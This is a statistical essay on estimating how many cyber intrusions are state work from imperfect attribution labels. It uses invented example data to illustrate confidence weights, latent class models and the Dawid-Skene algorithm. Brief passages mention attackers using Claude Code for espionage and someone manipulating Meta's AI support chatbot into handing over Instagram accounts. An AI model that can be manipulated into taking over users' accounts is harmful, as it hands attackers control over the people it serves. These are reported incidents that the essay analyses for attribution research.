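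The security company TrendAI instead grades each piece of evidence. Its *Threat Attribution Framework* assigns a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the evidence's credibility. A single internet address starts at D4, because attackers often rent or share addresses, whereas a custom program for loading malware starts at A2. Analysts then check whether the evidence agrees across the attacker, tools, infrastructure and victims, and whether they can rule out the best alternative explanation.

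The 2 in an A2 rating means "probably true", but the rating, like "high confidence", is not a probability of state responsibility. It applies to one item of evidence, and a genuine item can fit both a state and a criminal gang. TrendAI's temporary names can be misread in a similar way. In SHADOW-EARTH-007, for example, EARTH marks apparent espionage, which TrendAI describes as state-directed. The company does not regard such a name as a claim of attribution, so a coder should not enter a state label based on the name alone.

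### What published attributions state

Most official attributions give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 cases in which a government publicly tied an operation to another state. The United States made 109 of these attributions, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. The governments gave either one only "in a few instances".

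The governments often said little about their evidence either. Germany once referred to reliable findings without describing them, and a third of Australia's attribution statements mentioned advice from its intelligence agencies. Rupp and Paulus point out that publishing evidence can make an attribution more credible but can also expose sources and help attackers avoid detection. A missing confidence level therefore doesn't indicate low confidence. SC Magazine reported that Rob Joyce put confidence in White House attributions at "100 percent", which suggests that an official who omits a confidence level may have no doubt.

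Even assessments that use the official vocabulary can be hard to code. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election expresses "high confidence" that the GRU passed stolen material to WikiLeaks, but gives no likelihood term. It says the GRU "probably" began operations aimed at the election by March 2016, but gives no confidence level. For the judgement that those operations compromised the email accounts of Democratic Party officials, it uses only "we assess", with neither a likelihood term nor a confidence level.

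The same document shows why a confidence level can't have one fixed probability. The CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump's chances of winning, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA had moderate confidence. A table that converts high to 0.95 and moderate to 0.80 would give the same judgement two probabilities. This judgement was about motive, not about who broke in. But ODNI describes attribution as a series of such judgements, covering the likely perpetrator, the possible motives and whether a government ordered or led the operation, so a reader has to find out which of them the stated confidence applies to.

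British officials have sometimes put numbers beside the words. In July 2020, when Britain blamed Russian intelligence for attacks on organisations developing coronavirus vaccines, the National Cyber Security Centre was almost certain ("95%+") that the group APT29 belonged to the Russian intelligence services. It thought it highly likely (80–90%) that the attackers wanted information about vaccine research. These figures are more useful than words alone, but the first is the probability that APT29 works for Russia, and anyone labelling a particular intrusion also needs the probability that APT29 carried it out. If that were 90%, for example, multiplying it by 95% would give a probability of about 86% that the intrusion was the work of APT29 acting for Russia. The probability that any state was responsible would also include the chance that another state had done it.

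#### The GTG-1002 attribution

In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described the attacker as one "whom we assess with high confidence was a Chinese state-sponsored group". The full report's summary called the attacker a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a confidence level, so a coder who read only the summary would have none to record.

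The report described which stages of the attacks the AI carried out and what people did. But it did not publish the evidence that connected the group to China, or technical indicators such as internet addresses and file signatures that other investigators could have compared with their own records. Security researchers criticised the missing indicators, and some also doubted Anthropic's claim that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. That doubt has little bearing on who the attackers were, because Anthropic could have exaggerated the AI's role and still identified them correctly.

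Anthropic could see how its own accounts were used, so it had evidence that outsiders lacked. This is a good reason to take the attribution seriously, but outsiders can't tell how strongly that evidence pointed to a state. If high-confidence labels were given a weight of 0.95, each successful intrusion in the campaign would count as 0.95 of a state intrusion. That weight would be the one applied to high-confidence labels in general, since nobody outside Anthropic could have calculated it from the published evidence. Targets that the attackers failed to enter would not be counted.

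### How readers interpret the words

Even when a writer follows a scale, readers may not. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early survey of how people used these words, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

Later experiments come mostly from climate science, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines its terms numerically. It uses "very likely" only for probabilities above 90%. Researchers built an alternative scale from the answers of about 350 Americans for each phrase. "Very likely" covered 65% to 100% under one of their methods and 75% to 100% under another. The researchers then tested the scale on people in Britain and Australia.

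Budescu and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 24 countries, published in 2014 as *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions were, but they matched those definitions better when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term.

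This kind of misunderstanding would probably affect attribution reports too, since the words and many of the readers are similar. A coder who reads "very likely" in a US assessment and enters 0.70 has made the usual mistake, and should have entered a value between 0.80 and 0.95. The experiments can't help with confidence levels, because those have no official numbers to compare with readers' estimates. They also measure only whether readers understand what analysts mean, not whether the analysts are right.

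### How often intelligence judgements prove right

Analysts are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. To test this, a researcher needs many judgements with probabilities attached and a way to find out what happened.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes took 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports and compared the probabilities that analysts had assigned with the outcomes. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was assigning probabilities too close to 50%, and recalibrating the probabilities removed much of this underconfidence.

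*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, by Friedman, reports the opposite fault, overconfidence. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements that about 2,000 national security officials made in surveys. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. The two results are compatible because the Canadian analysts were writing about their own subjects in reports that colleagues reviewed, whereas the officials were answering survey questions on many subjects.

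Neither result provides a correction for attribution. Investigating an intrusion is more like the Canadian analysts' work than like a survey, but the analysts could learn from their mistakes because the events they forecast later happened or didn't. An investigator who mistakes a state for a criminal gang may never find out. Attackers also try to deceive investigators about who they are, and if they succeed, more experience or care may only make investigators more confident in the wrong answer.

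The two studies found errors in opposite directions, so a weight of 0.80 would rise if corrected with the Canadian result and fall if corrected with Friedman's. The method is still worth copying. If investigators recorded a probability with each attribution, others could check those probabilities against the cases that courts or released intelligence later settled.

### Adding up the probabilities

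Without such a record, an analyst can still assign each label an assumed probability that the intrusion was state work and add up the probabilities. If 20 intrusions each have a probability of 0.80, the expected number of state intrusions is 16. The sum is correct on average even when the labels are related, as when several victims belong to one campaign.

For the invented list, the calculation looks like this:

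| Label | Intrusions | Assumed probability of state work | Expected state intrusions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State, high confidence | 30 | 0.95 | 28.5 |
| State, moderate confidence | 20 | 0.80 | 16 |
| State, low confidence | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Criminal | 140 | 0.10 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | | 64 |

The state labels contribute an estimated 50 state intrusions and the criminal labels 14, so the estimated state share is 64 out of 200, or 32%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gave 67.

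The agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that either is right. All four weights are assumptions, and no official scale or published study supports using 0.95 for high confidence. A reader who thinks analysts are overconfident might prefer weights of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 for the state labels. With those weights, the state labels would contribute 46 instead of 50, and the total would be 60.

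The weight for the criminal labels matters more, because there are 140 of them. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the total to 57, and raising it to 0.15 increases the total to 71. Raising the weight for White House attributions from 0.95 to Joyce's 100% would add only 0.6 if there were 12 of them. An analyst has the least evidence for setting the criminal weight, since a firm that blames an ordinary ransomware gang has little reason to discuss whether a state might be responsible. Leaving the criminal labels out would give 50, but it would ignore state intrusions mislabeled as criminal.

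If a report gives a likelihood term instead of a confidence level, the term's official range can replace the assumed weight. The official American range for "likely" is 55% to 80%, so 20 intrusions labelled "likely" to be state intrusions would count as 11 to 16. The gap between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording alone. If a report gives both, the weight should come from the likelihood term, and the confidence level should determine how far to vary it.

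The 64 is also only an average. If the weights were exactly right and the intrusions unrelated, the variance of the number of state intrusions would be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the list, where *p* is each intrusion's weight. That sum is 19.7 here, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 and a 95% range of about 55 to 73. If 12 of the high-confidence labels came from one campaign, and so were either all correct or all wrong, the standard deviation would rise to 5.1. Neither standard deviation accounts for errors in the weights, which could easily matter more.

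#### Checking the weights against resolved cases

The weights should be checked against cases where the truth is now known. In the invented list used earlier, the checker examined 30 of the 60 state labels and 20 of the 140 criminal ones. Suppose those 30 included half of the labels at each confidence level, and the checker chose all the cases at random within each group.

| Label | Checked | State work expected from the weights | State work found |
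|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State, high confidence | 15 | 14.25 | 15 |
| State, moderate confidence | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| State, low confidence | 5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Criminal | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Among the intrusions labeled as state, the weights predicted 25 true state intrusions and the checker found 27. Chance would often produce a difference of that size, so there is no strong reason to change the weights. Replacing them with the observed rates would give 68 state intrusions in total, the same as the Begg and Greenes correction, which also uses the checked cases with each label.

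But the observed rate for high-confidence labels is 100%, and 15 cases are too few to establish that. If the true rate were 90%, all 15 would still be right about one time in five. If it were 80%, that would happen less than one time in 25. The result is therefore good evidence that high-confidence labels are right more than 80% of the time, but hardly any evidence on whether the rate is 90% or 99%. With samples this small, it is better to move the weights only part of the way towards the observed rates.

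The check also tests whether the levels carry any information. If moderate-confidence labels were right as often as high-confidence ones in a large sample, an analyst could give both the same weight. Different firms use different criteria, so it makes sense to check each firm separately once there are enough cases.

### Correcting the same errors twice

Someone who has added up the weights may be tempted to put the resulting 32% into the Rogan-Gladen formula, since the labels behind it are still imperfect. With the invented sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, this gives

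(0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.75 = 0.36,

or 72 state intrusions. The number looks plausible, but it corrects for the same errors twice. Each weight is a predictive value. The weights below 1 for the state labels already allow for criminals mistaken for states, and the 0.10 for the criminal labels already adds back the states mistaken for criminals. The formula expects the raw labelled share of 30%, from which nobody has yet removed these errors.

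Counting only the 30 high-confidence labels makes the estimate far too low. The labelled share falls to 15%, and the formula with the usual error rates gives 13%, or 27 state intrusions. But the sensitivity of 0.80 applies to state labels of all confidence levels combined. A stricter definition of a state label misses more state intrusions, so it needs its own sensitivity and specificity, estimated from verified cases.

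An analyst should therefore choose one method for the main estimate. The formula suits someone who has measured sensitivity and specificity, perhaps on cases from outside the list. Adding up weights suits someone who has checked the predictive values on the list itself, or whose only information is graded labels. Running both is a useful comparison as long as neither method uses the other's result.

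### Converting the weights through odds

The weights are predictive values, so a list with a different share of state intrusions needs different weights. Converting weights from one list to another is simple with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2, or 0.5.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a label points to a state. For a state label, it is the share of state intrusions that get the label divided by the share of criminal ones that do:

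likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

Multiplying the odds before seeing the label by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If a third of intrusions are state work, the odds are 0.5 before and 0.5 × 16 = 8 after. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which here is 8 / 9, or 89%. If only a tenth are state work, the odds rise from 1 / 9 to 16 / 9, or about 1.78, which is a probability of 64%. Both results match the predictive values found earlier by counting cases.

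For a criminal label, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.20 / 0.95, which is about 0.21. Such a label lowers the probability that a state was responsible to about 10% on the first list and 2% on the second.

If 20 of 200 intrusions were state work, skipping the conversion and using the first list's predictive values would give a count of 39, nearly double the true number. Most of the excess would come from intrusions labeled criminal.

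Graded labels can be converted in the same way. Suppose the analyst chose the four assumed weights for a list in which a third of the intrusions were state work, which is odds of 0.5. Converting each weight to odds and dividing by 0.5 gives the likelihood ratio the weight implies. For a list in which a tenth are state work, the odds are 1/9. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by 1/9 and converting the result back to a probability gives the weight for that list.

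| Label | Weight if a third are state work | Implied likelihood ratio | Weight if a tenth are state work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State, high confidence | 0.95 | 38 | 0.81 |
| State, moderate confidence | 0.80 | 8 | 0.47 |
| State, low confidence | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| Criminal | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

On the second list, an intrusion that analysts attribute to a state with moderate confidence is slightly more likely to be criminal.

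The conversion is right for predictive values measured or assumed for a whole list, but it can be wrong for the probability an investigator gave for a particular intrusion. An investigator who knows that states rarely attack firms like the victim may have allowed for this before writing "likely", and the conversion would then allow for it twice. Investigators seldom explain which starting probability they used, so the calculation is worth running both with and without the conversion.

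The conversion is also circular, because it requires the share of state intrusions, which the count is supposed to find. The usual solution is to guess a share, calculate the weights, add them up to get a new share, and repeat. For the invented list, a first guess of 10% gives 39 state intrusions, or 20%. Repeating the calculation with 20% gives a higher total, and the estimate eventually settles at about 31%, or 62 intrusions. Starting from a third or a half leads to the same figure.

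After the calculation is repeated, the estimate no longer depends on the first guess, but it still depends on the likelihood ratios, which here come from the assumed weights. If the original weight for criminal labels had been 0.05 instead of 0.10, the estimate would have settled at 26%, or 52 intrusions.

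## Estimating error rates from several sources when the truth is unknown

The corrections so far work best with a verified set, which nobody has published for attribution. However, some intrusions have labels from several sources, such as a security vendor, a government and the victim's own investigators. Under certain assumptions, we can estimate how often each source is wrong from how their labels agree and disagree, even without knowing the truth about any of the cases.

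### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two sources that are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on about 90% of cases. Two that are each right only 60% of the time agree about as often if the second copies the first in four cases out of five. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that people who give the same wrong label count as agreeing, so high agreement doesn't establish that the labels are good.

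Researchers often use kappa instead, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. But kappa also depends on how common state intrusions are. In an invented example, two independent sources each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If states carried out a third of the intrusions, the sources agree on 83% of them and kappa is 0.60. If states carried out only 5%, the sources agree on 89% but kappa is 0.33, even though their sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

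Walter and Irwig warn against treating one source as the truth, as medical researchers may do when they assume that a senior clinician is always right. Suppose the vendor and the government have both labelled the 200 invented intrusions. Both call 32 of them state work, the vendor alone calls 28 state work, the government alone calls 11 state work, and both call the other 129 criminal. If the government is always right, there were 43 state intrusions, and the vendor has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 82%. If the vendor is always right, there were 60, and the government made the mistakes. Both accounts fit the four counts perfectly, and so do many others, including one with 67 state intrusions in which both sources make mistakes.

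### The latent class model

A latent class is a true class that nobody observes directly. The latent class model assumes that every intrusion is truly either state or criminal, and that each source has its own sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that the sources err independently once the true class is fixed, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Write *T* for the true state share and use *V*, *G* and *I* for the vendor, the government and the victim's investigators. The probability that all three say "state" is then

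*T* × *Se*ᵥ × *Se*ɢ × *Se*ɪ + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *Sp*ᵥ) × (1 − *Sp*ɢ) × (1 − *Sp*ɪ).

The first part covers state intrusions that all three sources label correctly, and the second covers criminal intrusions that all three wrongly label as state. The other seven patterns have the same form, except that wherever a source labels an intrusion "criminal", its *Se* becomes 1 − *Se* in the first part and its 1 − *Sp* becomes *Sp* in the second.

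The data can determine the unknowns only if there are at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns. Two sources can produce four patterns of labels, but the frequencies must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns, the state share and two error rates for each source. In general, *R* sources and *S* groups of firms give (2ᴿ − 1) × *S* independent frequencies and, if each source has the same error rates in every group, 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

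| Sources | Groups of firms | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

This is why Walter (1984), in *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, recommended using three observers instead of two. In his example, three radiologists independently evaluated a series of patients.

#### Two sources and two groups

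With only two sources, a second group of firms can take the place of the third source. Hui and Walter (1980) worked out this case for medicine in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. The two groups must have different shares of true cases. Labels from a group where state intrusions are rare help a lot in estimating specificity, because most state labels there are mistakes, while labels from a group where they are common help more in estimating sensitivity.

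Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. Using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. But those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and because they all had the disease, their results can't be used to check the estimates of false positives.

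For attribution, the groups might be defence contractors and makers of consumer software. Their state shares probably differ enough, but a government may well investigate a break-in at a contractor more thoroughly, so its error rates would also differ between the two groups. Groups can also turn out to have shares that are too similar. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite in African livestock, was meant to compare live animals with those in abattoirs, but the disease was about equally common in both, so the researchers had to combine the groups and rely on prior assumptions about the tests.

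Even with enough frequencies, every solution has a mirror image that fits equally well. If one solution has a third of the intrusions as state work and fairly accurate sources, the other has two thirds as state work and sources that are usually wrong. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the standard test does better than chance, which is also reasonable to assume of a working security firm.

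### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

With three sources, the estimates usually come from an algorithm that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed for errors in patient records. It works like this:

1. Make a first guess at each intrusion's true class, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the state share and each source's sensitivity and specificity.
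3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each intrusion is state work.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an intrusion with a probability of 0.90 as nine tenths state and one tenth criminal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose all three sources have labelled the 200 invented intrusions. The vendor has the same 60 state labels and error rates as the analysts in the earlier sections. The last two columns show the result of the first round.

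| Vendor | Government | Victim's investigators | Intrusions | Probability of state work | Expected state intrusions |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State | State | State | 22 | 0.998 | 22.0 |
| State | State | Criminal | 10 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| State | Criminal | State | 16 | 0.90 | 14.4 |
| State | Criminal | Criminal | 12 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Criminal | State | State | 6 | 0.87 | 5.2 |
| Criminal | State | Criminal | 5 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
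| Criminal | Criminal | State | 16 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Criminal | Criminal | Criminal | 113 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

In step 1, the majority label is "state" in 22 + 10 + 16 + 6 = 54 cases, or 27%. In step 2, the vendor agrees with the majority on 48 of those 54 cases and 134 of the other 146, so the first estimates of its sensitivity and specificity are 0.889 and 0.918. The same calculation gives 0.704 and 0.966 for the government, and 0.815 and 0.890 for the victim's investigators.

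Step 3 applies these rates to each row. For the 12 intrusions that only the vendor called state work, the two parts of the model are

state: 0.270 × 0.889 × 0.296 × 0.185 = 0.013

criminal: 0.730 × 0.0822 × 0.966 × 0.890 = 0.052.

The probability of state work is therefore 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.052), or 0.20. The majority vote counted these 12 intrusions as certainly criminal, but the new estimate is that about 2 were state work. Adding up the last column gives about 56 state intrusions instead of 54. With that total, step 4 lowers the estimate of the vendor's sensitivity to 48.3 / 56.1, or 0.86.

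A second round gives 58 state intrusions. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the total rises slowly over further rounds until it settles at about 68.

| | First estimate | Final estimate | Rates used to invent the table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendor, sensitivity / specificity | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| Government, sensitivity / specificity | 0.70 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.98 |
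| Victim's investigators, sensitivity / specificity | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| State intrusions | 54 | 68 | 67 |

The algorithm recovers the invented rates almost exactly without any verified cases. This is the best it could do, because the sources in the example err independently and the counts are rounded averages with no random scatter. The estimate would be less accurate for a real list of 200 cases. If the victim's investigators had called 2 of the 22 unanimous cases criminal, the estimate would have converged to 74 instead of 68.

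The category with the highest final probability can also differ from the majority's choice. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose one category and a third chooses the other. The probability that the majority is right is 11%, because the third annotator is much more reliable and the majority's category is rare.

The algorithm can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that the result can depend on the starting guesses, so it is worth trying several. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) say in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1 when samples are small. They prefer a Bayesian version, which works like the Bayesian model for a single source and avoids such extremes.

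### When sources share their mistakes

The assumption that sources err independently is easiest to defend when the sources don't know each other. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends it for crowdsourcing on the grounds that the labellers are usually strangers in different places. It is much harder to defend for attribution, because vendors share technical indicators, governments read vendors' reports, and victims often hire a vendor to investigate. For example, Symantec relied on other investigators' work on Lazarus when it linked the Bangladesh theft to North Korea.

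Suppose that two sources each mislabel 5% of criminal intrusions as state work. If they err independently, both mislabel the same intrusion in 0.25% of cases. If one copies the other, this happens in 5% of cases, twenty times as many. Because the model cannot represent copying, it can fit the extra agreement only by overestimating the accuracy of both sources.

The next table shows how large this effect is in the invented example. The government copies the vendor's label in none, half or all of the cases and makes its own judgement in the rest. The true number of state intrusions is 67 throughout.

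| Estimate from the model | No copying | Half copied | All copied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendor's sensitivity (truly 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Vendor's specificity (truly 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Investigators' sensitivity (truly 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Investigators' specificity (truly 0.90) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| State intrusions (truly 67) | 67 | 63 | 60 |

If the government copies all of the vendor's attributions, the vendor appears to be perfect and the corrected estimate equals the vendor's raw count of 60. The victim's investigators, the only independent check on the vendor, appear less accurate than they are, because the model counts every disagreement with the other two sources as the investigators' mistake. The analyst could mistake this result for proof that the raw count needs no correction.

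Sources can make the same mistakes without copying anyone, because some intrusions are harder to attribute than others. Suppose that two sources each recognise 95% of the state intrusions in an easy half and 65% in a well-disguised half. Each source's overall sensitivity is 80%, so the model predicts that 4% of state intrusions will escape both. In fact, more than 6% do, even if the sources work independently. In the extreme case, a disguise fools every source. The model then classes those intrusions as criminal, and comparing the sources' labels cannot correct the error.

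Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured the effect of wrongly assuming independence. They simulated four medical tests, two of which gave related results in people with the disease, under 504 combinations of conditions with 1,000 data sets each. The model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests by about 9 percentage points, and occasionally by 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Its 95% intervals for those two sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people in each data set, this fell to about 5%, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value.

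The usual checks for this problem are unreliable. They compare how often each pair of tests agreed with how often the fitted model predicts they should. The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74% of the data sets, but it identified the related pair in only 12% and wrongly pointed to the two unrelated tests in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues think that the model tends to fit the pair with the highest agreement, usually the related one, and then fails to fit the others. So if such a check pointed to the government and the victim's investigators, the vendor and the government might still be sharing mistakes instead. With three sources and one group of firms, even this check is impossible, because the model has seven unknowns and only seven frequencies to estimate them from.

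### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to model the dependence. For the invented vendor and government, the probability that both recognise a state intrusion would be 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 if they were independent. A dependence term, estimated from the data, adds between 0 and 0.12 to this. A second term does the same for criminal intrusions. The two terms raise the number of unknowns from seven to nine, so three sources and one group of firms are no longer enough. A second group would give 14 frequencies for 10 unknowns. Okkaoglu and colleagues warn that including terms for every pair of sources usually makes the model impossible to estimate, so the analyst should add them only for pairs with a known reason for dependence, such as a government that buys the vendor's reports.

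A simpler approach is to merge sources that copy each other and keep only the label of the one that did the work. This adds no unknowns, but merging the vendor and the government leaves only two sources, so the method then requires a second group of firms. Merging also discards any independent work the government did.

Hui and Walter suggest avoiding the problem by choosing sources with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, for which they consider independence reasonable. Their example of two skin tests doesn't meet this standard very well. In attribution, a government relying on intercepted messages and a vendor relying on malware would be a better pair than two vendors analysing the same files, though a good disguise might still fool the first pair.

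Models that give each case its own difficulty address disguises more directly. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) propose one in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* for situations where Dawid and Skene's model is too simple. But three labels are very little evidence of how hard a particular intrusion was to attribute, so these models suit crowdsourcing, where an item may have many labels, better than attribution.

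Informative priors can make up for missing data. The software by Pullin and colleagues starts with a prior that each source is right about 60% of the time, and gives this roughly the weight of eight earlier ratings. An analyst could use a stronger prior based on experts' opinions, but the estimate would then depend partly on that prior. With two sources and one group of firms, a longer list of intrusions won't remove this dependence. A strong prior that the vendor is nearly perfect leads to about 60 state intrusions, while the same prior about the government leads to about 43, and the difference remains however many intrusions have the same mix of labels.

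A few verified cases are usually more useful than any of these because they can reveal shared mistakes directly, but verifying them takes work that the method was meant to avoid. Suppose someone has verified 100 criminal intrusions, and consider the two sources that each mislabel 5% of such intrusions. If the sources are independent, the expected number of shared mistakes is 0.25, and three or more would occur by chance less than once in 400 times. Three shared mistakes would be strong evidence of dependence, though they wouldn't show whether the cause was copying or a convincing disguise.

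For a list of intrusions, it would be safer to fix the true class of the verified cases in every round of the calculation than to use them only to set the starting values. That way, the rest of the data can't pull the estimates away from them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to labels from just two language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Labels from two labellers alone aren't enough to determine their error rates, so the results must depend heavily on those starting values and on the study's prior assumptions.

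### Looking for copying in public data

An analyst who knows who made each attribution and when can look for signs that one source copied another. EuRepoC's attribution file is a good place to start because it records each attribution of an incident separately. The analyst can first sort each incident's attributions by date to see which source usually comes first. If the government nearly always follows the vendor and nearly always agrees with it, the government may be copying, but two competent sources working independently would also agree on most cases.

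Mistaken labels reveal more than correct ones about whether a government's attributions are independent of a vendor's. When a vendor's label later proves wrong, the reader can check whether the government had repeated it, whether the government's statement cites the vendor, and whether the government changed its attribution only after the vendor did. An independent government should sometimes have disagreed with the vendor before the correction. Publication dates can mislead, however, because the government may have tipped off the vendor privately long before either published anything.

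*Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, comes close to such a study. It records who publicly attributed each of 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018, taken from a Council on Foreign Relations dataset of state-sponsored operations.

| Who attributed the incident | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| Private organisations only | 48 |
| Governments only | 15 |
| Both | 7 |
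| Nobody | 12 |

They suggest that some of the seven joint attributions involved coordination, as with the WannaCry ransomware, or relied on anonymous government sources. Others, such as those for the hacks of the Democratic National Committee, appeared independent. They did not measure how often one source repeated another's mistakes.

Seven incidents are far too few for a latent class model. The dataset also covers only incidents already considered state-sponsored, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often sources mistake criminals for a state. Dawid and Skene's model can handle missing labels, but the simple version assumes that a source's silence has nothing to do with who was responsible. Governments are probably more likely to speak up when they suspect another state. An analyst could allow for this by treating "no statement" as a third label that the government uses at different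 rates for state and criminal intrusions. With the vendor and the victim's investigators as the other two sources, this gives 11 independent frequencies for 9 unknowns. But the analyst would still have to assume that the government's silence doesn't depend on what the other two have said, and a government may see no need to speak once a vendor has named the culprit.

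## Handling unattributed intrusions and more than two classes

Nobody has publicly named or classed the attacker in 150 of the 350 invented intrusions, and the calculations so far have left these intrusions out. Gaps of this size are normal. EuRepoC added 162 operations to its database in the second quarter of 2026, and only about 56% of that quarter's incidents had a public attribution when Zettl-Schabath and colleagues reviewed them. For the previous quarter, a chart from EuRepoC (2026) appears to show 92 operations without an attribution, about half of the 187 that Zettl-Schabath and colleagues counted.

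These figures cover all kinds of victims and include attacks that only disrupted a service, so they are a rough guide to the gap for technology firms. In the invented example, 57% of the intrusions are attributed.

### Who stays unattributed

Leaving out the unattributed intrusions probably biases the state share, because they are almost certainly not a random sample of all intrusions. Extortion gangs mostly identify themselves, while spies don't. Rottinger and colleagues think that missing disclosures and attributions hide many victims of Chinese activity, which would make states more common among the unattributed intrusions than among the attributed ones.

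But many of the unattributed intrusions look like ordinary crime. EuRepoC tracked 41 ransomware attacks in EU member states in 2025, and only 23 were publicly attributed to a ransomware group. The other 18 probably lack an attribution partly because EuRepoC relies on public reports and doesn't track the gangs' own websites. Rottinger and colleagues found that most attacks on companies providing digital services to European municipalities were still unattributed in February 2026. Nobody has named the intruders at Miljödata, the Swedish data provider, but they demanded 1.5 bitcoins.

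An analyst could reduce the number of unattributed intrusions with little effort by searching the gangs' websites. The search would find only intrusions by criminals and by states posing as criminals, so the intrusions still unattributed would resemble the attributed ones even less.

In other cases there is little evidence of who was responsible. In late May 2026, according to Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, somebody manipulated Meta's AI support chatbot to take over the Instagram accounts of well-known people, including an inactive one belonging to Barack Obama, and anti-American posts followed. A state, a group of hacktivists or a bored teenager could have done this.

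Some intrusions are unattributed only because they are recent. EuRepoC finds that the vast majority of the incidents it records are eventually attributed. Germany blamed the Russian group APT28 only in 2025 for an August 2024 intrusion at its air traffic control, although the press had pointed to Russia soon after the breach. A Chinese operation breached the Czech foreign ministry's network in 2022, and the political response came in May 2025. Outside analysts may also start late. According to EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, European media reported incidents an average of eight months after they began.

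### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious way to treat the 150 unattributed intrusions is to consider every possible number of state intrusions among them. After correcting for labelling errors, about 67 of the 200 attributed intrusions are state work. If none of the 150 are, the state share of all intrusions is 67 out of 350, or 19%. If all of them are, it is 217 out of 350, or 62%. The true share must lie between these worst-case bounds, as long as the 67 is right.

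| Assumed state share of the 150 | State intrusions among the 350 | State share | State intrusions per firm per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 67 | 19% | 0.13 |
| 15% | 89 | 25% | 0.18 |
| 33%, like the attributed ones | 117 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 142 | 40% | 0.28 |
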